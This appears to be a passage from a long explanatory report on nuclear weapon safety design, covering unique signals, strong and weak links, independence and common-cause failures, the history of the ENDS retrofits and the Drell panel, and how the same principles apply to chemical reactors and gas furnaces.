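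The expansion also interferes with lock-up. A simple alternating series of pulses would normally lock the strong link at once, which is the safe result. But the equipment would never pass on such a series, because eight runs of identical events cannot represent it. The equipment screens out most of the wrong patterns, so the strong link has fewer chances to lock.

Tests can also leave a copy of the signal behind. If technicians send the real signal to check the equipment, they may forget to erase it, or the erasing circuit may fail. Some memory devices also tend to return to the data they held last or most often. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend a test signal that deliberately breaks the rules for unique signals, such as ABB repeated eight times. It exercises the same equipment but is so unlike a real unique signal that a leftover copy would do no harm.

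Operational needs sometimes override the rule against storage. Some bombs hold the signal in a temporary memory (a buffer) until the aircraft releases them. This lets the crew cancel the order and bring the bomb home without operating the strong link. But it also puts a complete, correct signal next to the strong link, so safety depends critically on erasing the buffer reliably.

The crew also need to know whether the buffer holds the right signal. The safest way is to send its contents back to the console and compare them with the operator's key. Some designs instead check the signal inside the weapon system and report only "correct" or "incorrect". Cooper objects that a damaged circuit might then test patterns until one passed the check and send only that one to the strong link, which would never receive the wrong event that makes it lock. At Cooper's rough estimate of 20 milliseconds per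 check, the circuit could make about 130 million tries a month, nearly eight times the number of possible 24-event patterns.

### Intent and trajectory signals

Modern weapons typically have two strong links. One responds to an intent signal, which comes directly from a person. The other has traditionally responded to a trajectory signal, which equipment in the weapon generates or releases when its sensors detect the motion of a real delivery. A person still starts this process by launching the missile or releasing the bomb, but nobody enters the signal's pattern.

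A trajectory signal has the same advantage as the older environmental sensors, because a weapon in storage should not receive it even if somebody enters the intent signal by mistake.

An accident can resemble flight. At Goldsboro, the bomb's sensors correctly detected a fall that nobody had ordered. Converting the sensors' readings into a 24-event pattern doesn't solve this problem, because the equipment that does the conversion has to contain or generate the pattern. If an accident satisfies the sensors, that equipment sends the correct signal, no matter how unlikely random pulses would be to produce it.

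Cooper adds that the stages of a flight are not independent. Designers have tried to base events on a lanyard being pulled, a battery starting, wings unfolding and a motor firing. These often happen in a fixed order, so one early fault can set off several of them. In one missile design, 16 checks produced the 24 events, and two of the checks had nothing to do with flight. Repeating the first two checks, which took place before the flight, could have generated the entire signal. Cooper credits a Sandia colleague, Marty Fuentes, with discovering these flaws in the mid-1990s.

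Stricter checks can reduce safety. Suppose the equipment sends the correct event only if a measurement, such as altitude or speed, falls within narrow limits, and otherwise sends the opposite event. A missile that behaves in a completely unexpected way may fail every check. The equipment would then send the exact opposite of the correct pattern, and a single fault that swapped A and B would turn it into the correct one.

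In the late 1970s Sandia began combining the trajectory signal with information from the operator, so that the second strong link could no longer open on sensor data alone. Cooper calls this an interim solution, because both strong links then depended partly on the same human input.

Sandia's safety engineers preferred "double intent", in which a person supplies two separate, unrelated signals, ideally from two keys. A form of it first appeared in the Pershing II missile. Two later warheads would have accepted double intent, but neither entered service. With double intent, designers don't need to build a unique signal out of flight data. Separate sensors can still check the flight and block an armed weapon that has not been through a proper delivery.

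## Independence: combining safeguards without a shared weakness

Adding a second strong link makes a weapon much safer only if an accident that defeats the first is unlikely to defeat the second too. This is the principle of independence, which Weaver lists as a fourth "I".

Independence has a supporting role. Wolfgang describes the 3I principles as "assisted by" independence and notes that the Walske criteria do not formally require it. This ranking makes sense because each of the 3I principles describes a way to keep a weapon safe. Independence describes only how two safeguards relate to each other, so two independent barriers can still both fail if each is weak.

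Brewer defines two things as independent when the state of one gives no information about the state of the other. Real hardware rarely meets this standard fully. For example, if investigators find one strong link broken after a crash, they learn that the crash was violent, which is a reason to suspect that the other strong link is damaged too.

### Three subsystems, two of which count in an accident

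Designers group a weapon's safeguards into safety subsystems, each of which should keep the weapon safe without help from the others. Donnell writes that a weapon needs at least three, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal environments. Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation on Reliability*, gives their names and limits:

| Subsystem | Highest failure probability allowed | Counts in normal environments | Counts in accidents |
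|---|---|---|---|
| Arming | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Intent | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Trajectory | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| All that count, if independent | | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 10^6 |

The safety argument doesn't rely on the arming subsystem, although it may still work in an accident. In Wolfgang's example of a power line falling on a warhead, engineers assume the accident has bypassed this subsystem and count only the two strong links.

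Wolfgang explains that two subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents are much easier and cheaper to build than one that fails once in a million. They are also easier to check. According to Brewer, about 700 tests without a failure would give 50 per cent confidence that a subsystem meets the one-in-1,000 limit under one set of conditions. By the same calculation, a one-in-a-million limit would require about 700,000 tests.

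### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

The probability that subsystems A and B both fail is

P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed).

If A and B are independent, A's failure does not change the chance that B fails, so the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This exactly meets the limit for an accident.

Now suppose that one accident in 100,000 involves something that defeats both subsystems at once. If *c* is the probability of this shared cause, and *a* and *b* are the probabilities that each subsystem fails for its own reasons, Darby's formula gives

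*c* + *ab* − *cab* = 10^-5 + 10^-6 − 10^-11 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5.

This is eleven times the limit, even though the shared cause accounts for only about one in a hundred of each subsystem's failures.

Making each subsystem more reliable would barely help. Even if each failed for its own reasons only once in 10,000 accidents, the total would still be ten times the limit, because one event could still defeat both. Adding a third subsystem that the same event could defeat would have almost the same result. Designers have to make the shared cause rarer than one in a million, and nobody can measure a probability that small by testing the subsystems together.

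Subsystems can also fail together too often without any single event that always defeats both. Suppose that 99 accidents in 100 are too mild to damage either subsystem. In the remaining one, each has a one in ten chance of failing, regardless of what happens to the other. Averaged over all accidents, each subsystem fails once in 1,000, as required. But the probability that both fail is

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

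which is a hundred times the limit. Engineers therefore cannot multiply averages. Brewer allows the multiplication only if each subsystem reaches one in 1,000 in all abnormal environments, including the worst.

### Where shared failures come from

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those where one failure causes another and those where an outside event causes both. Goldsboro had examples of each. The high-voltage switch depended on the ready/safe switch, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated several safeguards at once.

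Fire is the most obvious outside event that eventually weakens both strong links. The weak link therefore protects the weapon when the strong links are no longer independent.

A single cause can damage different parts in different ways. In Brewer's example, lightning strikes a system and causes a minor short circuit in one part, burns a second, melts a third and moves a fourth to an unsafe position. Brewer calls this a common-cause failure, and reserves the term "common-mode failure" for parts that fail in a similar way, such as three identical valves that a worker leaves open because of a faulty procedure.

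In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. Downer (2009) reports in *When Failure is an Option* that each system had its own pumps and fluid, that their power sources differed in design, and that the industry had considered a triple failure impossible.

Parts from one supplier or production batch can share a flaw. Darby gives an example of 500 weapon components, 80 of which are vulnerable to the same defect. The average failure probability across the 500 is 8.5 in 100,000, within the limit of one in 10,000 for a component, but there is a 3 in 100,000 chance that all 80 fail together. If the flaw is in one type of strong link, each affected weapon has only one working safety subsystem left in an accident, and the chance that its protection fails rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. If both strong links contain the same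 bad material, the weapon may have no protection at all. Darby therefore recommends a detailed evaluation if a common defect could affect more than 0.1 per cent of a safety subsystem's population, compared with a threshold of about 10 per cent for a weapon's reliability.

A design error can defeat a backup that is in perfect condition. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards because of a faulty accelerometer. Downer explains that the accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed unit would produce zero volts. The faulty unit instead produced a high voltage, which the computer handled incorrectly.

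Maintenance can give a shared weakness to parts that were designed to be independent. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same people checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines without seals, causing more than one engine to fail.

The hardest shared cause of failure to find is an assumption that everybody makes. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. They restarted only after the plane had glided down out of the cloud. The industry had considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Before 1968, weapon designers similarly relied on the assumption that damage would turn a weapon into a dud.

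### Remedies and their limits

The main remedy is diversity, or building safeguards that do the same job in different ways. Brewer recommends different materials, shapes, orientations, energy levels and methods of operation. Safeguards can also differ in timing. In one of Brewer's illustrations, one interlock takes ten seconds to operate, and another locks again unless it operates within 0.3 seconds. A brief jolt is too short to operate the first, and an accident would have very little time to operate the second.

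However, different designs may still have to survive the same hazards. Downer points out that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built for birds of less than four pounds, whatever its design. Darby notes that an electric pump and a steam pump may share a maintenance problem. Downer reports that experiments suggest diversity makes systems safer, but by less than complete independence would.

Designers can also put distance or a barrier between safeguards, but people may disagree about how much separation is enough. American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating the backup wiring in the Boeing 747-400. The Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process.

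Weapon designers can separate only some safeguards from each other. They want the two strong links to respond differently to an accident, but they want each weak link to be exposed to the same heat as the strong link it supports, so that the weak link fails first.

Fault trees can reveal a shared cause if the analyst draws it as a single event that leads to both failures. If the analyst draws two separate events, the calculation multiplies their probabilities and hides the connection. Yellman argues that event-sequence analysis, which traces events in order, usually handles related failures better. Neither method can include a connection that nobody has thought of.

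Engineers can also find some of these connections with the question that Spray and Cooper use to find hidden copies of the unique signal. Brewer suggests that two safety features may not be independent if a change to the enabling signal or energy would force engineers to modify both.

Sandia has a separate department to challenge the designers' claims. According to Brewer, it has its own funding and managers, reports directly to the laboratory's executives and can question any aspect of nuclear safety during a weapon's life. This protects assessors from pressure to approve a colleague's project, but it doesn't ensure that they think differently from the designers. Downer notes that separate teams tend to produce similar designs if they come from similar professional cultures and receive the same description of the problem. Brewer also warns that checkers are much more likely to make errors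 than the person who did the original work, because they usually expect to find few.

### The case against adding safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that backups can make a complex system more dangerous. Each one adds parts, which may interact in ways nobody expects. According to Downer, Perrow thought the Space Shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not fully predict its behavior.

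The political scientist Scott Sagan built on this theory in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. An extra safeguard may introduce a fault that disables all the others. People may also become less careful because they expect somebody else to catch mistakes, or take greater risks because they feel protected. Brewer's Sandia guidance for weapon engineers lists all three problems as reasons why people overestimate how independent safeguards are.

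Aircraft engines show how an extra part can do harm. In an example from Downer, an aircraft can fly on one engine, but each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Apart from that, the engines fail independently. With *n* engines, where *n* is at least two, the probability of losing the aircraft is

(1 − 0.99^*n*) + 0.09^*n*.

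The first term is the chance that at least one engine explodes, and the second is the chance that all of them fail without exploding.

| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

The second engine makes the aircraft much safer, but each additional engine makes it less safe. Boeing made a similar argument, with realistic figures, for giving the 777 two engines.

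Many backups also need equipment to detect a failure and respond to it, and that equipment can fail too. Adding a backup for it would require still more equipment. In 1989, a Boeing 737 crashed at Kegworth in England, killing 47 people, after one engine caught fire and the pilot shut down the other by mistake. Investigators suspected that somebody had miswired the warning system.

Backups can also hide faults. In 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because a rarely used backup part could fail without anyone noticing. The aircraft might then fly for a long time with no protection against a second failure.

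Sagan cites the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* as an example of excessive confidence. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he argues that managers approved a launch in unusually cold weather partly because a critical rocket joint had two rubber seals. They expected the second to hold if the first leaked, but the cold had stiffened both.

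### How far passive safeguards answer the objection

Strong links avoid some of these problems. An engine contains enough energy to destroy its neighbours, whereas a strong link in its safe position mainly blocks a path. Both strong links block it all the time, so no equipment has to detect that one has failed and switch to the other. If an extra strong link jams, the weapon will probably be a dud, which is bad for reliability but safe.

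Sagan also accepts that mechanical backups are usually unaware of one another, so they cannot become careless as guards can. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) likewise distinguishes guards from technical components that do not affect each other's performance. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation, but the security system it simulated had guards. Yellman thought an earlier article in the same journal, apparently Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

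Being passive is not enough. The shuttle's seals were passive but vulnerable to the same cold. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, zirconium liners that designers had added in case the core melted caused a partial meltdown. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, they blocked some of the coolant. An obstruction is dangerous in a reactor because the reactor needs cooling to stay safe, whereas a weapon is safe if nothing gets through. An added device could still make a weapon less safe if it stored energy or a copy of the unique signal near the strong links.

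Hidden faults also remain a problem. A strong link may stay in its safe position for decades, and its monitor can show that position without showing whether the metal would survive a fire. If one strong link has a hidden flaw, the weapon will seem as safe as before because the other still blocks the path.

Passive hardware design does little about human mistakes. In 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Sagan writes in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, that nobody checked the missiles because everyone assumed somebody else would. The pilots did not know they were carrying nuclear weapons, so they would not have followed the right emergency procedures if something had gone wrong. Rowan warns in *A Perfect Record* (2014) that risk assessments of nuclear weapons may not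 adequately account for human error and judgement.

There are good reasons to think that a second, different strong link makes a weapon safer, and Sagan's objection does not overturn them. But the claim of one in a million is much harder to support, because even a very rare shared cause of failure would push the probability above that limit. Brewer warns analysts not to rely too heavily on independence, and expects them to justify it on rigorous technical grounds in both normal and abnormal environments.

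## How the principles were adopted and what the safety record shows

Sandia had a workable ENDS design by 1972, but the first bomb to carry it, the B61-5, did not enter the stockpile until 1977. At the start of 1990 only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had it. These figures come from the Drell panel, a group of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, which reported to the House Armed Services Committee in December 1990 and saw no technical reason for further delay. The delay had been mostly due to money, military priorities and a long dispute over whether the old weapons were dangerous enough to be worth changing.

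### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and spent his first months reviewing the stockpile in light of the fire and crash tests. He concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft posed a high risk. According to Stevens, he proposed fitting ENDS to four older bomb types, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed. Sandia's senior managers heard the plan on 1 February 1974, and their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two other vice presidents argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research.

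Fowler and Peurifoy then briefed Ernest Graves, the general responsible for military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing. On 15 November 1974 Fowler set out the concerns in a formal letter to Graves. Fowler recommended that the government retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon between 1975 and 1985, and replace four others with new designs. In the meantime, he wanted officials to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risks and to restrict quick-reaction alert, in which loaded aircraft stand ready for immediate take-off, to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Peurifoy later said that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem.

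The main official response was a joint study of the whole stockpile. Stevens describes the reaction to the letter as mostly delaying tactics but praises the study's technical quality. Stan Spray and a colleague devised its method, which gave all the services one definition of "modern safety standards" and a way to rank weapons by the severity and likelihood of the accidents they might be in. The study postponed a decision, but it also meant that later arguments for retrofits rested on an analysis the military had helped to produce.

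Meanwhile Spray showed visitors the charred parts from his tests in what became known as the burned-board briefings. Graves attended an early one with Don Cotter, who held Walske's old post at the Pentagon, and both were reportedly furious. Cotter's assistant, Colonel Dick Brodie, who later joined Sandia, soon acted to make insensitive explosive mandatory in the only new weapon then under development. Stevens estimated that Sandia had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people by mid-1985, roughly 800 of them outsiders, and that the total audience had reached about 5,000 by 1990. Stevens was one of the campaigners, so his descriptions of their opponents call for some caution.

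### New weapons first

Peurifoy had no power over weapons the services already held, but a new weapon needed Sandia's approval before it could enter the stockpile. The writer Eric Schlosser, who interviewed him, reports that Peurifoy refused to sign the release for any new bomb or warhead that lacked the new safety devices. He met little resistance, and by his account the Air Force supported the devices as long as they did not require changes to its aircraft, extra work for crews or its own money.

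Applying the principles to older weapons was much harder. In 1977 Brodie drew up a schedule of retirements, retrofits and replacements that the weapons factories had the capacity to carry out. The Department of Energy sent a version to the Pentagon the following year. In March 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the goal in principle, but it preferred replacement and would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the retrofit programmes, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17.

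Safety work on the Mark 28 bomb began in 1984. A loose nut had armed a bomb of this type in 1962. The money ran out a year after the work began, and the programme did not resume until 1988. A presidential task group wrote in 1985 that it was "distressing" that modifications had started only in 1984, even though the technical means had been available since 1973.

### The case for waiting

Peurifoy put the cost of a retrofit at roughly $100,000 per weapon. The White House budget office estimated that retrofitting the Air Force's two most widely used bombs would cost $360 million. The country could have afforded this, since the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend $10 billion or more on equipping its B-52s with cruise missiles. But the Defense Nuclear Agency warned that retrofits would probably reduce the funds for future weapons. Those weapons would have ENDS, so improving old bombs could delay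 safer replacements.

Commanders also had to be able to respond to an attack immediately. Every bomb sent to a factory for modification, and every aircraft taken off alert, reduced that ability. They saw the accident risk as speculative, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident, whereas the Soviet threat was the reason for having the weapons.

They also had some reason to distrust safety devices. In the mid-1960s a safety mechanism that Livermore had added to the W47, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, caused so many problems that officials had almost no confidence the warhead would work. Livermore spent four years trying to fix it, and the Navy eventually had to replace all the warheads. The batteries in early coded locks could run down without warning and leave a weapon locked.

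The W47 shows that a safety device can make a whole class of weapons unreliable, which violates the "always" half of the always/never rule. That risk was a good reason to introduce ENDS in new designs, where engineers could test the device and the weapon together. After 1977, it became a weaker argument for leaving old bombs unchanged, because the services had ENDS weapons and could see how reliable they were.

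By the late 1980s the Air Force was arguing that better fire precautions had made another accident like Grand Forks unlikely, and that the few remaining old weapons would soon leave the inventory. Stevens mentions changes to firefighting at bomber bases and to B-52 engine-start drills, and thinks the Sandia briefings helped bring them about. Such changes make accidents less likely whichever weapon the aircraft carries, and they can start long before a factory modifies a bomb.

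Imminent retirement is also a sound reason not to spend money on a weapon, if the weapon is then retired. Sandia's own managers had made the same argument in 1974. The weapon that caused the most concern by 1988 was on Fowler's list and still in service. A timeline that Stevens reproduces shows that several projects to replace it ended without producing a new weapon.

### The Moe review and the last old missile on alert

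That weapon was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried, with a W69 warhead. In 1988 the Strategic Air Command was still loading about a thousand of these missiles onto bombers on alert. The Drell panel later described two accidents that particularly worried safety engineers: a fire during an engine-start drill, and another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber near the runway.

In 1988 Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had advised the White House, led a review of how the Department of Energy managed weapon safety. The SRAM-A became its main example. The review concluded that attention to safety had "waned" and that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until officials resolved the outstanding issues. One of its recommendations was a weapon safety committee led by the Energy Department, which the government set up in 1989.

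Moe's group was not entirely independent of the campaign. Peurifoy was its technical adviser, Stevens was a consultant and Brodie was its executive secretary. The group's members had wide experience and may well have reached the same view without these three, but their agreement was weaker evidence for Sandia's case than agreement from complete outsiders would have been.

Moe briefed officials in both departments with little effect. The breakthrough came partly by luck, when Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, visited Sandia in April 1989 and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn raised the matter with Energy Secretary James Watkins, who took it to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney.

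The first result was another study. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who wrote its terms, insisted that it estimate specific probabilities. The Energy Department had long objected to such estimates because it considered the old hardware's behaviour in an accident too unpredictable to quantify. While the study was under way, the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the SRAM-A on alert. Cheney ordered the missile taken off alert temporarily on 8 June 1990 and made the order permanent in December, 16 years after Fowler's letter.

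The joint study appeared in July 1990 and found the missile's safety inadequate. According to Stevens, it used fault trees, and Sandia's own risk specialists did much of the work. The method that Sandia's safety engineers distrusted had therefore supported their conclusion, but showing that a weapon is clearly worse than a one-in-a-million limit requires much less precision than showing that it meets the limit.

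Stevens attributes the outcome to personal commitment, persistence, knowledge of how the system worked, good luck and a leak to the press. The timing probably mattered as well, because the Cold War was ending, and by 1990 taking a missile off alert weakened the country's security much less than it would have in 1974.

### What the Drell panel found

The panel's figure of 52 per cent meant nearly half the stockpile did not meet the 1968 safety criteria. The panel wanted ENDS in every weapon. It did not think taking older weapons off alert was enough, because the services would load them again in a crisis, when conditions would be most stressful.

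Insensitive explosive had spread even more slowly. It entered the stockpile in 1979, but only 25 per cent of weapons had it by early 1990. Using it could substantially reduce military performance. In the warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, it would have meant cutting the missile's range by perhaps 10 per cent, carrying seven warheads instead of eight or accepting a smaller yield. The Navy chose performance over the safer explosive in 1983, partly because it thought that submarines were isolated enough for the safety benefit to be minor. ENDS required no comparable sacrifice in performance, and the panel called it "relatively simple and inexpensive", so the delay in adopting it is harder to justify.

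The panel praised the government for quickly modifying certain nuclear artillery shells once a serious concern arose. It also reported that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads than older two-dimensional models had. Those simulations modeled what happens after the high explosive goes off, which ENDS cannot control.

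### The stockpile after 1990

Retiring weapons solved much of the remaining problem. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation critical of nuclear weapons, wrote that most of the Drell panel's concerns no longer applied and listed retirements first among the reasons. Wolfgang reported in 2012 that all modern weapons in the stockpile followed the ENDS principles.

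In 2014 Weaver described the safety of the arsenal as fairly robust. The refurbished W76-1 submarine warhead was then in full production with more advanced strong and weak links, and the planned B61-12 bomb would also have new ones. Planners had set aside more substantial safety improvements to the B61-12 because of the cost and time required. Most experts at a 2012 workshop were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads. They worried more about cost, command and control, and security threats, especially cyberattacks.

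These judgements are more than a decade old, and some come from the laboratory that designed the safety systems. The Department of Energy's 2026 order shows that the department still wants safety improvements, but the order sets requirements and does not measure how well the weapons meet them.

### What the clean record proves

No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, either before ENDS or since. It is tempting to credit the later part of this record to the new design, particularly because serious accidents also became much rarer. But the expected number of accidental detonations in a year is

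accidents per year × weapons exposed per accident × probability of detonation per exposed weapon.

ENDS reduces only the last of these. A strong link cannot prevent a bomber from crashing or a mechanic from dropping a tool.

Of the 32 accidents on the official list, 31 happened between 1950 and 1968, or about 1.6 a year. At that rate, there would have been about 13 more from 1969 to 1976, but the list has none. No weapon in the stockpile had ENDS during those eight years, so ENDS can't explain the drop. The end of airborne alert in January 1968 is a much better explanation. It can't be the only one, because many of the listed accidents happened before airborne alert began in the late 1950s. Changes in how the services stored and moved weapons must also have helped.

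None of the 32 accidents on the official list tested the new design, because all of them involved older weapons. The only listed accident after 1968, at Damascus in 1980, involved an old type of warhead without ENDS. Less serious incidents have continued, but a fire that leaves the warhead undamaged, like the one in a Wyoming silo in 2008, barely tests its strong and weak links.

The 23 weapons exposed to fire by 1968 were also too few to reveal a design much worse than the limit allows. If each exposure had the same independent chance of causing a detonation, the chance that all 23 would survive is as follows:

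| Chance of detonation per exposure | Chance that all 23 survive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.998% |

Weapons 10,000 times more dangerous than the Walske criteria permit would probably have produced the same safety record. Weaver notes that people could use this record to argue that the old safeguards were working. Treating it as proof was a mistake, as it would be to treat the years since 1977 as proof that ENDS weapons meet the one-in-a-million limit.

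The record also does not show that the country was merely lucky. If the true risk per exposure was one in 10,000, the old weapons missed the standard by a factor of 100, but a detonation in any given accident was still very unlikely. The accident reports are more informative than the number of detonations because they show which safeguards had already failed. The Drell panel wanted those who considered a weapon safe to bear the burden of proof in any dispute, and did not think a lack of evidence of danger was enough.

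### Evidence for the design itself

The best evidence for ENDS comes from comparing how old and new parts respond to the same damage. A stray voltage that would operate an old ready/safe switch leaves a strong link safe, and a melted capacitor, unlike the old fuses, does not work again when it cools. In each case, engineers found a way the older safeguard could fail and replaced it with a part that does not fail that way. Even without accident statistics, this supports the claim that an ENDS weapon is safer than its predecessor in the same accident.

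Some of the numerical claims are better supported than others. The Drell panel reported that detailed analyses and tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead less than once in a thousand times, over a very broad range of accident conditions. It accepted combining two independent strong links to reach one in a million, but wrote that nobody could physically confirm such a figure for every contingency. Later computer models and physical tests have strengthened the evidence, but they still can't confirm the figure for every contingency.

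## Which physical systems the principles suit

Many industrial systems hold energy or chemicals that could kill people if they escaped. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have argued since the 1990s that the 3I principles could protect these systems too. The laboratory's brochure for general readers, *What is Surety*, claims that "the very same" principles already help with national problems of reliability, safety and security. Brewer more cautiously hopes that other high-consequence fields may benefit, and suggests applying the inside-out search for hazards to nuclear power reactors and biological research facilities.

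The brochure's success stories are weak evidence for the 3I principles. They include 75 per cent fewer fights at a New Mexico high school, better repairs for ageing aircraft and extra capacity on the San Francisco area's rapid transit system. Sandia's skills in security, materials and control systems may well have helped, but none of these projects paired a barrier with a part designed to fail first.

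The brochure's scale of four levels of protection is more useful. Ordinary goods are at the lowest level, where a warranty or a replacement is enough if something fails. Commercial air travel is at the second level and relies on highly trained people who adapt to changing circumstances. Reactor cooling systems and older nuclear weapons are at the third and rely on engineered safety measures. Modern nuclear weapons are at the top because their safety rests, as far as possible, on the laws of nature. Sandia recommends higher levels for more serious consequences, but air travel is only at the second level even though an airliner crash is very serious. Something besides the consequences must therefore limit which systems can reach the top.

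Brown and Takahashi (2018), also at Sandia, warned that a safety method that suits one field may be wrong for another. Their paper, *Philosophical Approaches to Safety for High Hazard Facilities*, compared seven fields, including nuclear power, munitions and space launches with radioactive material aboard. Nuclear power plants relied on probabilistic risk assessment, while munitions had to pass fire tests. Only three of the seven fields used design features that rule out a risk altogether.

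### A chemical reactor that stops itself

Ekman and colleagues at Sandia illustrated the weapon safety approach with a chemical reactor. Many industrial reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. If the cooling cannot keep up, the reaction runs away and the rising pressure can burst the vessel. In their design, the catalyst sits on a support that decomposes above a set temperature, which stops the reaction before the vessel can burst.

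The vessel provides isolation by keeping the pressure and the chemicals away from people. The catalyst support acts as a weak link and provides inoperability, because heat destroys it before the vessel fails and the reaction cannot continue without it. Incompatibility comes from choosing chemicals that barely react without the catalyst.

An obvious alternative is a stronger vessel. Some invented numbers show why this may achieve little. Suppose that the reaction's heat output doubles with every 10 degrees Celsius, and that cooling increases in proportion to the difference between the reactor's temperature, *T*, and a coolant at 140 degrees. In arbitrary units,

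heat produced = 10 × 2^((*T* − 150)/10) and heat removed = *T* − 140.

The reaction's heat output and the cooling are equal at 150 degrees, the normal operating temperature, and again at 160. Between these temperatures the cooling is stronger, so the reactor returns to 150 by itself. Above 160 the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. Suppose also that every 10 units of surplus heat warm the reactor by one degree a minute, that the chemicals do not run out, and that pressure doubles with every 30 degrees. If the ordinary vessel bursts at 260 degrees, one twice as strong bursts at 290.

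| Stage of the runaway | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| From 170 degrees to 200, where the support decomposes | 7 minutes |
| From 200 degrees to 260, where the ordinary vessel would burst | 30 seconds |
| From 260 degrees to 290, where the stronger vessel would burst | 0.4 seconds |

Doubling the vessel's strength delays the burst by less than half a second, and the stronger vessel releases more energy when it bursts. A vessel strong enough to hold until the chemicals ran out would contain the whole runaway reaction, but its designers would have to know the highest pressure the reaction could reach. If they rely on the catalyst support instead, they mainly need to know that it fails before the vessel does.

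The support has to stop the reaction quickly, within 30 seconds in this example. If it decomposed at 180 degrees instead of 200, it would have more than two and a half minutes, but a smaller disturbance could ruin a batch. Weapon designers face the same compromise when they choose the temperature at which a capacitor fails.

The design also protects only against the catalysed reaction running away. Some chemicals decompose violently without a catalyst once they are hot enough, and destroying the support would not stop the decomposition. A fire outside the vessel could boil the contents and weaken the steel without any reaction. The designers would need other protection against these accidents, such as a relief valve.

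### A gas furnace

*Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* (Covan and Cooper, 1998) uses a gas furnace as an example to contrast the 3I principles with conventional practice. The main danger is that unburned gas collects in the furnace and explodes. The control system has to let gas in when the operator wants heat and keep it out otherwise, much like a strong link.

Conventional furnaces already use some isolation. According to the maintenance publication Reliable Plant, springs close the safety shutoff valves, so gas stops flowing if the power fails. Larger installations have two valves in a row, and some have a vent between them that carries any leaking gas outdoors while the equipment is off.

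These valves protect the furnace only if they seal properly. HSE's *Isolation and burner supervision*, a notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes an explosion at a furnace where three of the five valves leaked. Any two of the five, picked at random and fitted in series, would have had a 30 per cent chance of both leaking. The furnace also had no device to detect when the flame went out. HSE found that older equipment of this kind depended on experienced operators and correct procedures to prevent explosions.

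A flame detector can itself introduce a fault. Some burners have an ultraviolet sensor that produces a current when it detects a flame, and an amplifier uses this current to hold the fuel valves open. Heat Treat Today's *Redundant Flame Safety* warns that a knock or a sudden change of temperature can contaminate the gas inside the sensor, which may then produce a current without a flame. A check before each start normally catches this fault. But if the sensor failed in this way while the furnace was running and the flame then went out, gas could keep flowing until something else stopped it.

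To apply the 3I principles, engineers could design the valves to open only on a unique signal and add a part that melts in a building fire, permanently closing the gas supply. They could also test the valves for leaks regularly, because a barrier that leaks unnoticed does not provide predictable isolation.

None of these measures replaces the flame detector. A weapon's strong links may stay in their safe position for decades, but a furnace has to let gas in whenever it is heating, and during that time only something that responds to the loss of the flame can prevent an explosion. Frequent use also makes a rare fault more likely to occur eventually. A furnace that starts once a day for 20 years opens its valves about 7,300 times. If each start had a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault, the owner could expect about seven faults. Sandia allows a weapon's safety subsystem the same failure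 rate, but only in an accident, and most weapons are never in an accident.

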